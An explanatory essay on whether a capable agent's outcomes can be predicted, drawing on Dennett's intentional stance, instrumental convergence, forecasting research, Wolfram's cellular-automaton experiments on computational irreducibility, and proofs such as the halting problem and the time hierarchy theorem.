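| The goal | Your friend wants you to catch the flight | You arrive wherever your friend does want to go |
| Enough capability | Your friend can drive, plan and find the way | You get lost |
| A goal within reach | There is a road, and enough time | Even the best driver fails |
| A system that acts as an agent | When a road is closed, your friend takes another | A car rolling downhill stops wherever the ground happens to be flat |

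Capability makes an outcome predictable only relative to the opposition. In a game between two copies of Stockfish, we know that both sides are aiming at checkmate and are stronger than any human, but we can't tell from this which will win. Even a very strong program may lose to a good human player if it starts without its queen, because some positions are lost however well it plays. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the forecast that a smarter AI will reach its destination more predictably also assumes that no comparable agent is working against it.

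We can learn an agent's goal in several ways. For a chess program, we learn it from the programmers. Dennett argued that if natural selection had shaped creatures on a distant planet, we could assume that they mostly seek what helps them survive and reproduce, even if nobody could tell us anything about them. Arbital suggests a third source, the agent's record. If there is a short description of what its past actions have brought about, that description may be its goal, and we can expect similar results in future. But more than one goal may fit the record. A driver who has taken you to the airport twenty times may want you to catch your flights, or may want to buy coffee there. Both goals would lead to the same trips until you need to go somewhere else, such as the railway station.

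It is harder to say when a system acts as an agent at all. Taken loosely, the intentional stance fits anything, so Dennett's test is whether it gives us predictions that we could not otherwise have made. He observed that we could describe the lectern in his lecture room as believing that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. We would correctly predict that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that. People pass the test easily, but a thermostat barely passes, since an engineer understands it perfectly well without talk of beliefs.

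If a system has behaved as if it had a goal in every case we have seen, that is some evidence, but not proof, that it will do so in new circumstances. Dennett's comparison is an alarm clock, which you can predict by assuming that it works as designed until somebody fills it with liquid helium. The intentional stance fails in much the same way for people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, because no single set of beliefs and desires fits what they do. We need experiments to find out how consistently language models pursue any goal.

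The same doubt affects how to read a surprising move, which is bad news only if you have good reason to trust your opponent's play. Suppose a chess program, when working properly, would make a particular strange move in one out of a hundred positions like the present one, and when faulty picks at random from thirty legal moves. If faults affect one move in fifty, the strange move is about 94% likely to come from sound calculation. If faults affect one move in three, the figure is about 38%, and the move is more likely a blunder.

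### When the goal is uncertain

An observer who is unsure of an agent's goal can still make a forecast, by averaging over the goals it might have:

P(outcome) = Σ P(goal) × P(outcome | goal)

P(goal) is the probability that the agent has a given goal, P(outcome | goal) is the probability of the outcome if it has that goal, and the sum is over all the goals it might have.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent in front of the ten doors wants to avoid the prize and will open one of the nine empty doors. The chance that it finds the prize then falls from 100% to 70%. Our forecast of its action doesn't change. We still give each door a 10% chance, because from our point of view an agent that avoids the prize is equally likely to open any door.

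How much that uncertainty matters depends on how capable the agent is. Suppose the agent sees through the doors imperfectly. It forms a belief about where the prize is, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to have chosen any of the other doors.

| How often the agent is right about where the prize is | Finds the prize if it seeks it | Finds the prize if it avoids it | Forecast with a 70% chance that it seeks |
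|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (guessing) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | about 2% | about 57% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

An agent that can only guess finds the prize one time in ten whatever its goal, so we can predict its results without knowing what it wants. As the agent improves, its results depend more on its goal, until with perfect sight they depend on nothing else. This limits the claim that smarter AIs are easier to predict. We can predict a more capable agent's results more confidently if we know its goal, but while we are 30% unsure which goal it has, our forecast can't rise above 70%, however capable the agent is.

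Bostrom's 1998 forecast that the world would settle onto one of a small number of tracks is a sum of this kind with few terms. The sum becomes less useful when we can't list all the terms. If there is a 20% chance that the agent has some goal we haven't thought of, and the other 80% is divided 70 to 30 as before, the chance that it finds the prize could be anywhere from 56% to 76%.

Yampolskiy grants that we may learn to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty", though not all the steps that a superior intelligence would take to get there. He adds that in most real cases the goal itself may be known only in vague terms, such as "make the world better", and that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, most of which are unsafe or have bad side effects. In the example of the doors, we can know that the agent will find the prize without knowing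 whether it will use the handle or an axe. The formula applies just as well to the outcome "finds the prize and leaves the door in one piece", but to use it we would need to know whether the agent cares about keeping the door intact.

### Predictions that hold for almost any goal

We can make some forecasts without knowing an agent's goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different terminal goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because some things are useful for nearly any purpose. Suppose that all ten doors are locked and the only key is on a table. An agent that wants the prize and an agent that wants to open an empty door both need the key. We can be sure that either will pick it up, so being 30% unsure which agent we have doesn't affect the forecast. If we also allow a 10% chance that the system has no goal, in which case it would pick up the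 key only half the time, the forecast is still 95%.

P(outcome | goal) is nearly the same for every goal, so how we divide the probability among the goals hardly matters. This explains Arbital's remark that we may be more sure of an agent's instrumental strategies than of its goals. Its example is a giant machine that aliens have left behind. If we found metal pipes in it, we could guess that the builders wanted something hard that would keep its shape. If we found superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried energy efficiently between parts, without knowing what the energy was for. We might conclude that the builders were very intelligent and still have no idea why they built the machine.

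That inference goes from a finished machine back to its builders, which is easier than predicting what the builders would make. It also relies on our knowing what pipes and superconductors do. We could predict that an agent using physics we haven't discovered would seek energy, but not how it would do so. Its equipment might be as unrecognisable to us as an air conditioner would be to someone from the eleventh century.

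Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence's actions are unpredictable, but he also writes that instrumental goals are universal, that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them, and that they reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. "Universal" is too strong, because an agent whose only goal is to switch itself off within the next second has no use for more intelligence, and neither does one with a small task that it can already do perfectly. Dennett was more careful, saying only that his imaginary creatures, being rational, cannot be supposed to "normally desire their own destruction". Convergence holds for most goals that take time and resources to achieve, so how much it helps us predict a given agent depends on how likely that agent is to have such a goal.

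Convergent forecasts also leave out what people most want to know. We can predict that the agent will take the key without knowing whether it will find the prize.

### When the agent cannot see far ahead either

The airport forecast depends on your friend's ability to cope with whatever happens on the way. Some critics doubt that any agent can cope with the world as a whole, because the world is too hard to predict. Kaj Sotala discusses this objection in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), quoting the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued that uncertainty builds up so fast as you look further ahead that beyond a certain point more computing power no longer helps. In weather forecasting, the standard example, meteorologists have few measurements compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and small errors in the starting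 data grow until the forecast is worthless. If human affairs are like this, a superintelligence might not be much better than we are at getting what it wants.

Sotala agrees that such limits exist, but argues that we have no reason to think people are close to them. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The organisers scored them on the Brier scale, on which 0 is perfect and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. After the first year, the best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the rest. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and some spent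 only a few hours a day forecasting.

This shows that skill can extend the range of useful prediction, at least threefold in that contest. It doesn't show how much further a machine could extend it, since both groups were human. Sotala thinks there is room for improvement, because people can hold only about three causal factors in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop, while computer simulations already handle thousands of variables. He also notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

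Other evidence he cites supports the critics when forecasts cover longer periods. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. They suggested imagining the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. The century would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how. More intelligence might extend the range of such forecasts, but it could hardly supply information that nobody had.

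However, an agent can do well without knowing what will happen. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples of very uncertain activities that still reward skill. Suppose that a good poker player has a 55% chance of winning any one session. The result of a single session is hard to predict, but over a hundred independent sessions the player has about an 82% chance of winning more than half, and over a thousand the chance is above 99.9%.

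An agent can also correct its course. The thermostat holds a room at 20°C through weather that no meteorologist could predict a month ahead, because it measures the temperature and responds. Your friend doesn't need to know in advance that a lorry will block the bridge, because they can change route when it happens. An unpredictable environment is a much greater problem for an agent that must fix its whole plan at the start than for one that can adjust as it goes. If the environment is computationally irreducible, in Wolfram's sense, the agent has no shortcut for predicting its distant states, but it may not need one to reach its goal.

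Steering works only if the agent discovers its mistakes in time to correct them. A government that releases a foreign fish into a lake to control mosquitoes may learn twenty years later that the fish has eaten the lake's other species, when it may no longer be able to remove it. A far more intelligent agent would probably foresee more of the consequences, but if the lake is chaotic enough, it could not be sure of the outcome either. When a goal depends on a single decision with distant effects, we can know exactly what an agent wants, and that it is cleverer than any of us, and still be unable to say whether it will succeed.

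## Computational irreducibility in experiments with simple programs

A lake is hard to forecast partly because nobody can measure everything in it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that some systems would stay hard to forecast even if we knew every detail of them. His evidence comes from programs whose complete rules fit in a sentence and that anyone can run with a pencil and squared paper. These programs have essentially no intelligence, so if we can't predict them, it isn't because they are smarter than we are.

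### Rule 90 and its shortcut

The programs are cellular automata. The simplest kind has a single row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Wolfram numbered these *elementary* rules by reading the eight assigned colours as a binary number. Drawing each new row below the last gives a picture of the program's whole history, with time running down the page.

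Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces triangles nested inside larger triangles. You can find the colour of a cell far down the picture much more quickly than by filling in every row above it.

A route leads down the picture from the first cell, moving one place left or right at each step. Two routes that arrive at the same cell cancel each other out, so a cell is black exactly when an odd number of routes reach it. A route that takes t steps and ends x places to the right of the start must include (t + x)/2 steps to the right. The number of ways to choose which steps go right is the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + x)/2), so this is the number of routes to the cell. If t + x is odd, no route reaches the cell and it is white.

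For example, the cell two places to the right after six steps has t = 6 and x = 2, so (t + x)/2 is 4. C(6, 4) is 15, which is odd, so the cell is black.

You can find out whether a coefficient is odd without calculating it. By a theorem of the mathematician Édouard Lucas, C(t, k) is odd exactly when no binary digit of k is larger than the digit of t in the same place. In binary, 6 is 110 and 4 is 100. No digit of 100 is larger than the matching digit of 110, so C(6, 4) is odd. For the centre cell of the same row, k is 3, or 011. Its last digit is 1 and the last digit of 110 is 0, so C(6, 3), which is 20, is even and the cell is white. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) uses the same theorem to find a formula for another elementary rule.

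Comparing digits saves a lot of computation for distant rows. A million has 20 binary digits, so 20 comparisons give the colour of any cell in row one million. Running the rule to get the same answer would mean working out hundreds of billions of cells.

### Rule 30 and Wolfram's claim

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell copies the colour of its left-hand neighbour. If either is black, it takes the opposite of the left-hand neighbour's colour. From a single black cell, Rule 30 produces regular stripes down the left side of the picture, but most of the rest looks random. The centre column, directly below the first cell, begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and nobody has found a pattern in how it continues.

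*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) gives a formula for Rule 30 in which black is 1 and white is 0. A cell's new colour is the remainder after dividing p + q + r + qr by 2, where p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells in the previous row. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which has a shortcut much like that of Rule 90. In the column next to the centre of Rule 150, the colour of the nth cell depends only on whether n, written in binary, ends in an even or an odd number of zeros. Rules 90 and 150 only add cells together, so you can work out the pattern from each starting cell separately and overlay the results. The product term in Rule 30 makes that impossible.

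Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if there is "no way to significantly reduce the amount of computational work needed" to find out what it will do. He first proposed the idea in the early 1980s, and he strongly suspects that Rule 30 is an example. Proving it would require a precise meaning for "significantly", and the formal definitions came later.

Irreducibility would limit every predictor, whereas the argument that predicting an agent requires equal intelligence only limits predictors less intelligent than the agent. If Rule 30's centre column has no shortcut, even a superintelligence would have to do the full computation to find its trillionth cell, though it may have faster hardware.

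Wolfram thinks irreducibility is common because of his *Principle of Computational Equivalence*, the claim that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. If so, a brain or computer trying to predict Rule 30 would have no general advantage over it, and we should not expect it to reach the answer first.

According to Wolfram's *What Is Ruliology?* (January 2026), the main evidence for the principle is that some very simple programs are *universal*, which means that with a suitable starting arrangement they can carry out any computation that any computer can. Rule 110, another of the 256 elementary rules, is universal. So is a Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) with only two states and three colours. Wolfram offered a prize in 2007 for settling whether this machine was universal, and Alex Smith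 won it within months by proving that it is. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (October 2026), Noronha assigned three trivial rules to the cells of a row in a repeating sequence and found that together they behave like Rule 110. From random starting rows, they settled into this behaviour more than 90% of the time.

These results show that very simple rules can produce sophisticated computation, but not that any particular run is irreducible. As Wolfram points out, a universal system can perform any given computation from *some* starting row, but this doesn't establish what it does from a particular row, such as a single black cell. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal, either. The principle also doesn't mean that all complex systems are equally good at any given task. Rule 110 could run a chess program, but only if its starting row encoded one.

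### The Rule 30 Prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column, starting from one black cell.

| Question | What computers have found | What anyone has proved |
|---|---|---|
| Does the column never fall into a repeating cycle? | No cycle in the first billion cells | It never becomes permanently black or permanently white |
| Are black and white equally common in the long run? | 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white in the first billion | Nothing |
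| Does finding the nth cell always take at least about n steps of work? | No method that comes close to n steps | A way to do slightly less than the n² steps of the obvious method |

All three questions are still open. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of an independent project on the problems, listed them as open in October 2026.

Mathematicians have made the most progress on the first. Each new cell in Rule 30 has either the same colour as its upper-left neighbour or the opposite colour, so anyone who knows a column and the one to its right can work out the column to its left. In 1986 Erica Jen used this to show that no two columns can both fall into a repeating cycle. If two adjacent columns did, every column further left would have to repeat on the same cycle, starting from the same row. A column far enough to the left is still white at that row and stays white for more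 than a full cycle, so it would have to stay white for ever. But the left edge of the pattern is always black and eventually reaches every column to the left.

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, September 2026) proves that the centre column of the pattern grown from a single black cell never becomes permanently white or permanently black. If the column stayed white from some row on, the column and the right half of that row would together determine the row's left half, which would have a black cell at every odd distance from the centre beyond a certain point. That would require infinitely many black cells, but every row of a pattern grown from one cell has only finitely many. A permanently black column fails in the same way, with black cells at every even distance. Condrey used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, for drafting, scripts and references, and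 reports deriving the proofs independently of it. Whether the column could eventually alternate between black and white, or repeat any longer cycle, is unresolved.

Nothing like this holds for Rule 90. If you start it with two black cells and a white one between them, the centre column stays white forever because the cells on either side of it always match.

Rule 30's centre column shows no cycle in its first billion cells, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the column never starts repeating. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays one colour for at least a million more. Rule 30 could in principle do the same after a trillion steps, although he doubts it.

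On the second question, the count is about what a fair coin would give. Black is ahead by 50,076 in a billion cells, and a fair coin would give one side a lead at least that large about one time in nine. So we can forecast the total quite well with no idea what the next cell will be. If the colours in the starting row are chosen by fair coin tosses, black and white are provably equally likely everywhere below it. Each new cell copies or reverses the cell above and to its left, and this keeps the odds even because the choice between copying and reversing doesn't depend on that cell's colour. The proof doesn't apply when we start from a single black cell, because that starting row has no randomness.

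The third question concerns irreducibility directly. The obvious method takes about n² operations, because it fills in all the cells on which the nth one depends. *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) gives a slightly faster method for any automaton with a single row of cells. It builds a table of what the rule does over k steps, then uses the table to jump k rows at a time. The table grows so quickly with k that the best choice of k is only about the logarithm of n, so the work falls from n² to n²/log n. This saving grows without limit, but extremely slowly. A table for jumps of 27 steps would take up 4.5 petabytes, and the paper estimates that a program using it would overtake a well-written ordinary program after about 60 years of running.

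A shortcut like the one for Rule 150 would be a much bigger improvement. A machine that reads the binary digits of n one at a time, starting from the last, can find the colour of the nth cell in Rule 150's off-centre column with only four internal states, because it only has to track whether the number of zeros is even or odd. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) reports that a machine of this type would need at least 8,191 states to produce Rule 30's centre column. This rules out smaller machines of this type, but not larger ones or other methods.

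Wolfram has also searched the column with statistical tests, neural networks and large families of small programs, and found no regularity. For years Mathematica used Rule 30 to generate its random numbers, and nobody reported a legitimate failure of randomness. This is good evidence that no easy shortcut exists. But until the 1990s everyone assumed that computing a distant digit of pi required computing all the digits before it, and in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them. Plouffe's method still takes at least about n steps for the nth digit, so finding a similar method for the column would not mean that the answer to Wolfram's third question is no.

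### Predicting the broad pattern

Rule 30 is partly predictable even if its centre column isn't. On the left side, the diagonals parallel to the edge settle into short cycles. Every diagonal near the right edge also repeats, with a cycle whose length is a power of two. Wolfram calls these regions *pockets of reducibility*, aspects of an irreducible process that someone can predict with little computation. He holds that every irreducible system contains some.

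The pockets in Rule 30 don't extend to its centre. The centre cell of row t lies on the t-th diagonal from either edge, and the diagonals' cycles soon become very long as t grows. The 54th diagonal from the right repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. There also seems to be no shortcut to the cycle lengths themselves. Rowland's *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* lists them for the first 121 diagonals and reports no obvious way to find the next one in less than exponential time.

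The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked systematically for predictable aspects of cellular automata. They asked whether cellular automata become simpler when you ignore the detail, just as a physicist can find the pressure of a gas without following each atom. Their method, called coarse-graining, divides the row into blocks of N cells and gives each block a single colour. They then looked for a new rule that uses only the colours of the blocks and correctly gives each block's colour N steps later. If such a rule exists, you can discard the detail at the start, run the new rule, and get exactly the same broad picture as if you had run the original rule and discarded the detail at the end.

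In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried this on all 256 elementary rules and succeeded with 240. Twelve of the sixteen failures were Rules 30, 45 and 106 and their equivalents (the same rules with left and right or black and white swapped), all of which look random. The other four were Rule 154 and its equivalents, which behave much more simply. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether they had failed for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason.

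Coarse-graining makes it possible to predict one feature of Rule 146, even though the rule's pattern looks random and nobody has found a shortcut for its individual cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both of its neighbours are black. Three adjacent black cells can only come from five adjacent black cells in the row above, so a solid black stretch loses a cell from each end at every step, and no new stretch of three or more ever forms. If the longest black stretch in the starting row is 99 cells, we know without computing any cells that no stretch of three or more will remain after 49 steps. We can't predict anything else from the coarse picture, because from then on it is entirely white while the individual cells go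 on changing.

Some of the 240 successes are trivial, including the one that seems most impressive. Rule 110 is universal, and Israeli and Goldenfeld count it as proven to be irreducible, yet they coarse-grained it to Rule 0, in which everything turns white after one step. They used the fact that the five-cell pattern white, black, white, black, white can appear only in Rule 110's starting row. If you colour a block of five cells black when it shows that pattern and white otherwise, every block is white from the first step on. This correctly predicts whether the pattern will appear at any step, but few people would want to know that. More informative descriptions of Rule 110 simplified it only slightly. With blocks of eleven cells, they could reduce the 2,048 possible blocks by 463, or less than a quarter.

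Even so, the trivial result shows what a safety guarantee would look like. It establishes a property that holds forever, even though the system can carry out any computation. If the forbidden pattern were dangerous, the result would be very valuable. But Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for any description that would work, whereas someone concerned with safety needs the answer to a particular question.

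Israeli and Goldenfeld argued in a longer follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, that the chance of finding a coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. This supports the view that outcomes can be predictable when details aren't, but only for descriptions we can choose after seeing the system.

### Programs that fail late

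In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), Wolfram asked what these experiments imply for software. He looked in tiny Turing machines for bugs, meaning behaviour that a program's user did not foresee and did not want. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape of cells. At each step the head reads the cell under it and, following a fixed table, writes a colour, moves one cell left or right and changes its internal state. Wolfram wrote a number n on the tape in binary, started the machine, and read the tape once the head had moved to the right of where it started.

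Among the machines with three states and two colours, 8,934 correctly compute n + 1 for every n. Others come close, such as one that is right for every number from 0 to 14 but gives 20 for 15. With four states, about nine million of the four billion machines compute n + 1 correctly, and one of the others is right for every number up to 62 but gives 72 for 63.

Other machines broke rules that only forbid certain behavior. One produced only even numbers until n = 32, when it produced 9. Another returned answers normally until n = 42, when it began using more and more of its tape without end, and a third went into an infinite loop at n = 151. The longest delay in the essay comes from a program written in combinators, a notation consisting only of nested symbols. It showed no sign of stopping after 100,000 steps but stopped after 137,356,329.

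Anyone who had tested the first of these machines on the numbers from 0 to 14 would have concluded that it worked. An agent's record is also a finite list of successes, which counts against trusting the agent because of it. Wolfram traces such surprises to irreducibility, but the failure at 15 has a much simpler cause. In binary, 15 is 1111, and adding one to a number that ends in several ones means carrying a digit past all of them. This machine fails on every number that ends in four ones, which is one number in sixteen. A tester who tried fifty large numbers at random would have had about a 96% chance of catching the error. Someone who studied how the machine handles carrying could have predicted the failure exactly, so it was the choice of test cases that misled the tester.

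Studying how a program works can also show that it will never fail. Wolfram's second set of experiments used cellular automata with three colours. The task was to turn a block of n coloured cells on a white background into 2n coloured cells. Many automata do this in a complicated way, and some look reliable until they reach a particular size. One first fails at n = 14, another at 24 and another at 32.

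One of the complicated automata always finishes with 2n cells. Wolfram first tried to establish this by plotting how long the pattern takes to settle down, which is about 9n steps, with random-looking variations. The plot couldn't guarantee the result, because a larger variation might occur beyond the cases plotted. He then looked at the whole pattern and noticed that a white boundary, which he calls the rind, encloses the complicated part. It follows from the rule that the rind either stays where it is or moves left, so the interior can never escape. But the interior might still have gone on for ever without settling. Only two colours appear inside the rind, and they follow elementary Rule 122. The rind can stop moving only if one of those colours dies out, which never happens under Rule 122. The rind therefore keeps moving left until the interior is gone, leaving 2n cells.

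Wolfram reached this conclusion without a formula for the interior. It is a pocket of reducibility that includes what the user wants to know. Another automaton in the same essay looks much the same and doubled its input correctly for every size up to 100,000, but he found no similar argument for it. So two programs can have equally good records and equally complicated behaviour even though we have a guarantee of correct results for only one of them.

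For some of the smallest Turing machines he obtained formal proofs that cover infinitely many inputs at once. He thinks proofs can't solve the problem in general, because no finite proof can summarise everything an irreducible program does. He also suggests that a program is worth running only if we can't foresee everything it does, and that in such cases there is usually a lot we can't foresee.

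The doubling automaton answers part of this, because its steps are complicated but its result is certain, as with a chess program that will beat you. A navigation program is a more useful example. We run it because we don't know the best route, but we can prove beforehand that every route it suggests will use only roads on the map. Wolfram accepts that we can sometimes guarantee one property of a program's output without being able to foresee the rest, but he denies that we can count on this for whatever property we want.

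### Games between programs

A month earlier, Wolfram had made simple programs compete against each other in *Games between Programs*. The main game was matching pennies, in which both players choose one of two moves at the same time. The first player scores 1 if the moves match and loses 1 if they don't, and the second player gets the opposite score. Each program used a fixed procedure to choose its next move based on its opponent's previous moves.

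Most of the players were *finite state machines*, which have a few internal states, each with an assigned move. The opponent's latest move determines which state comes next. A machine that copies whatever its opponent did last needs only two states. There are 22 different strategies with two states and 956 with three.

The best 2-state machine scored an average of 0.151 per round against all the 2-state machines, matching about 58% of the time. The best 3-state machine scored 0.593 against the same opponents, matching about 80% of the time, largely because it ended up behaving just as many of them did.

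Extra states alone don't help a machine win, although this result looks like evidence that a more capable player wins more predictably. Every contest between a 3-state and a 2-state machine has a mirror image with the opposite result, in which the second machine makes the reverse of every move and the first reads each move the other way round. The average score of all 3-state machines against all 2-state machines is therefore exactly zero, and knowing only that a machine has three states would not let you predict which side will win. The 0.593 belongs to the best of 956 candidates, picked after Wolfram had seen the results.

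Wolfram also evolved larger machines with a crude procedure. He started with a random machine, changed one detail at random, kept the change if the average score did not fall, and repeated this many times. This produced a 10-state machine that beats all 22 two-state machines by eventually matching all their moves. It seems to work because it has enough states to use a different group of them against each opponent, and the opponent's moves determine which group it enters.

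Without following the 10-state machine's states, we can be sure that it will beat any 2-state machine, which is the kind of forecast that defenders of predictable outcomes have in mind. But we are sure of this because all 22 contests have been run. The 10-state machine had not evolved against the 956 three-state machines. It scored an average of 0.603 against them but lost to some, and Wolfram's account gives no way to tell which without running the contests.

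Running these games takes little computation. Two 2-state machines have only four combinations of states, so within four moves they return to an earlier combination and repeat themselves from then on. Wolfram concludes that there is "basically no choice but to run them", which is true here, but the first few rounds are enough to learn the result of an endless game.

A game between simple programs can be hard to predict when the players are cellular automata that use the opponent's entire history as their starting row. Their memory grows as the game goes on, so their moves need never repeat. Wolfram tried the sixteen simplest rules of this kind. The rules he numbers 6 and 7 behave simply on their own, but when they played each other, the moves became irregular, and the winner was still unclear after 500 steps. Even an observer who knew both programs perfectly and had watched all 500 steps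 would have had no good forecast of the winner.

Of the essay's results, this one most favours Wolfram's side, because the outcome is unpredictable as well as the moves. But the two rules are evenly matched, like two copies of Stockfish, and nobody claimed to be able to predict the winner between equals. The prisoner's dilemma result is more troubling for forecasters. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. The final ranking of the best 3-state machines emerged only after more than 500 rounds, so a ranking that seemed settled earlier could still change.

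But the most successful cellular automata tended to be the easiest to predict. The best of the sixteen rules in matching pennies either repeats one move or alternates between two, and it forces its opponent to do the same. Among 19,683 rules with three colours, the highest-scoring rules also tended to behave simply, while the rules with the most complicated behaviour had average scores close to zero. For finite state machines, Wolfram found no strong connection between complexity and success.

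Being harder to predict didn't make these programs better players. This is some evidence that a winning strategy need not be incomprehensible, but the opponents in the tournaments followed fixed rules and could not exploit a predictable player. In matching pennies, a player who can predict your next move beats you every time. When Wolfram let two machines evolve in turn, each adapting to the other, the lead passed back and forth.

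Wolfram found all these players by listing every program of a certain size or by random mutation, and none of them plans. They don't consider what the opponent might do next or compare the results of different moves. Wolfram used the score to measure success, but the machines didn't use it to choose their moves. A losing machine keeps following the same table, unlike a driver who takes another road when the bridge is closed.

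## What mathematics proves about the limits of prediction

Experiments can show that nobody has found a quicker way to predict a program than running it, but ruling out every quicker way, including those nobody has thought of yet, takes a proof. Mathematicians have such proofs for some questions about programs. These proofs hold for predictors of any intelligence, whereas Yampolskiy's argument compares the predictor's intelligence with the agent's. How much the proofs establish about a real agent depends on their assumptions.

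### No program can judge all programs

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the *halting problem*, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that such a program exists, and call it Judge. Given the text of any program and an input for it, Judge always answers "stops" or "runs forever", and is always right.
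2. Write a second program, Contrary. Given the text of a program, Contrary asks Judge whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
3. If Judge answers "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Judge answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Judge answers that Contrary stops, it runs forever, and if Judge answers that it runs forever, it stops.
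5. Judge is wrong about Contrary, so no program can do what Judge was supposed to do.

A question is *undecidable* if no single program gives the right answer in every case. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, shows that every question about what a program computes is undecidable, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

Questions about safety run into the same obstacle. A checker that could tell, for any program, whether it will ever delete a file could also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program that doesn't use files will stop, we could add a last line that deletes a file and run the checker on the result. The new program deletes a file exactly when the original stops.

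Both theorems concern a single method that must work for all programs. For any one program, either a checker that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs forever" is right, though we may not know which. Designers can also write programs they can prove things about, such as the navigation program that uses only roads on the map. Turing's proof rules out a checker that always gives the right answer, but not one that sometimes replies "don't know" and is right whenever it does answer.

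The halting problem limits what we can prove about individual programs, as Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) mention in passing in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. For any system of axioms that proves only true statements, there is a machine that never stops although the axioms do not prove that it never stops. Otherwise we could find out whether any machine stops by running it while searching through all possible proofs, until it stopped or we found a proof that it never does. Stronger axioms may settle the question for that particular machine, but they will leave it open for others.

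Turing's machines also have an unlimited tape. A program with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, so it must either stop or return to an earlier state and loop forever, so in principle we can always find out whether it stops. This is little help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than two thousand digits.

For most purposes, a greater limitation of these theorems is that they concern what a program will *ever* do. Anyone can find out what it will do in its next million steps by running it for a million steps. If they need to know beforehand, the question is whether they can find out with much less work.

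### Why no general predictor can be much faster

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem* in 1965. In Zwirn and Delahaye's version, programs that are allowed more time can always solve new problems, provided the time increases by a factor that grows faster than log n, where n is the length of the input. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in about n² steps.

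The proof is Turing's argument with a time limit. Suppose a fast predictor exists. Given the text of any program that answers yes or no within a billion steps when run on its own text, the predictor correctly predicts the answer in at most a hundred million steps. We can then write a program that runs the predictor on any text it receives and gives the opposite answer. This program takes slightly more than a hundred million steps on the same kind of machine, well within the limit, so the predictor must be right about it. But when the program is run on its own text, it gives the opposite of the predicted answer, so the predictor is wrong. Therefore no such predictor can exist.

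The argument does not rule out a slow predictor. A predictor that runs each program and reports the answer may need a billion steps or more, and the program that contradicts it would then take too long to be among the programs it has to predict.

Zwirn and Delahaye apply the theorem to a universal machine, one that can run any program. They show that, for an input of n symbols, no other machine can do the same job more than about (log n)² times faster. For a million symbols this factor is about 400, which is small for a computation that takes a trillion steps.

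Only speed-ups that grow with the size of the problem count here, because another theorem shows that packing many symbols into each cell can make a Turing machine a thousand times faster on long inputs.

This result is the closest thing to a proved form of computational irreducibility. A predictor that has to be right about every program can hardly do better than run them. The proof shows that any fast predictor is wrong about some programs, including one built to contradict it. But it doesn't rule out a fast predictor that is right about every program anyone will ever want to use, or a shortcut for a particular process such as Rule 30.

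It also doesn't apply to single events. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for computing any particular finite result is one that just prints it. A short program exists that would print Stockfish's moves in tomorrow's game, but nobody can tell today which program it is, because other programs print other moves.

### Agents that learn what someone has predicted

The program in the proof defeats the predictor because it contains a copy of the predictor. An agent that can find out what someone has predicted about it is in a similar position. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that this makes human behaviour essentially unpredictable, even if every choice has a cause. He imagined a person who wants above all to act against a prediction. This person has the same information as the predictor and can reason the same way, so they can work out the prediction and do the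 opposite.

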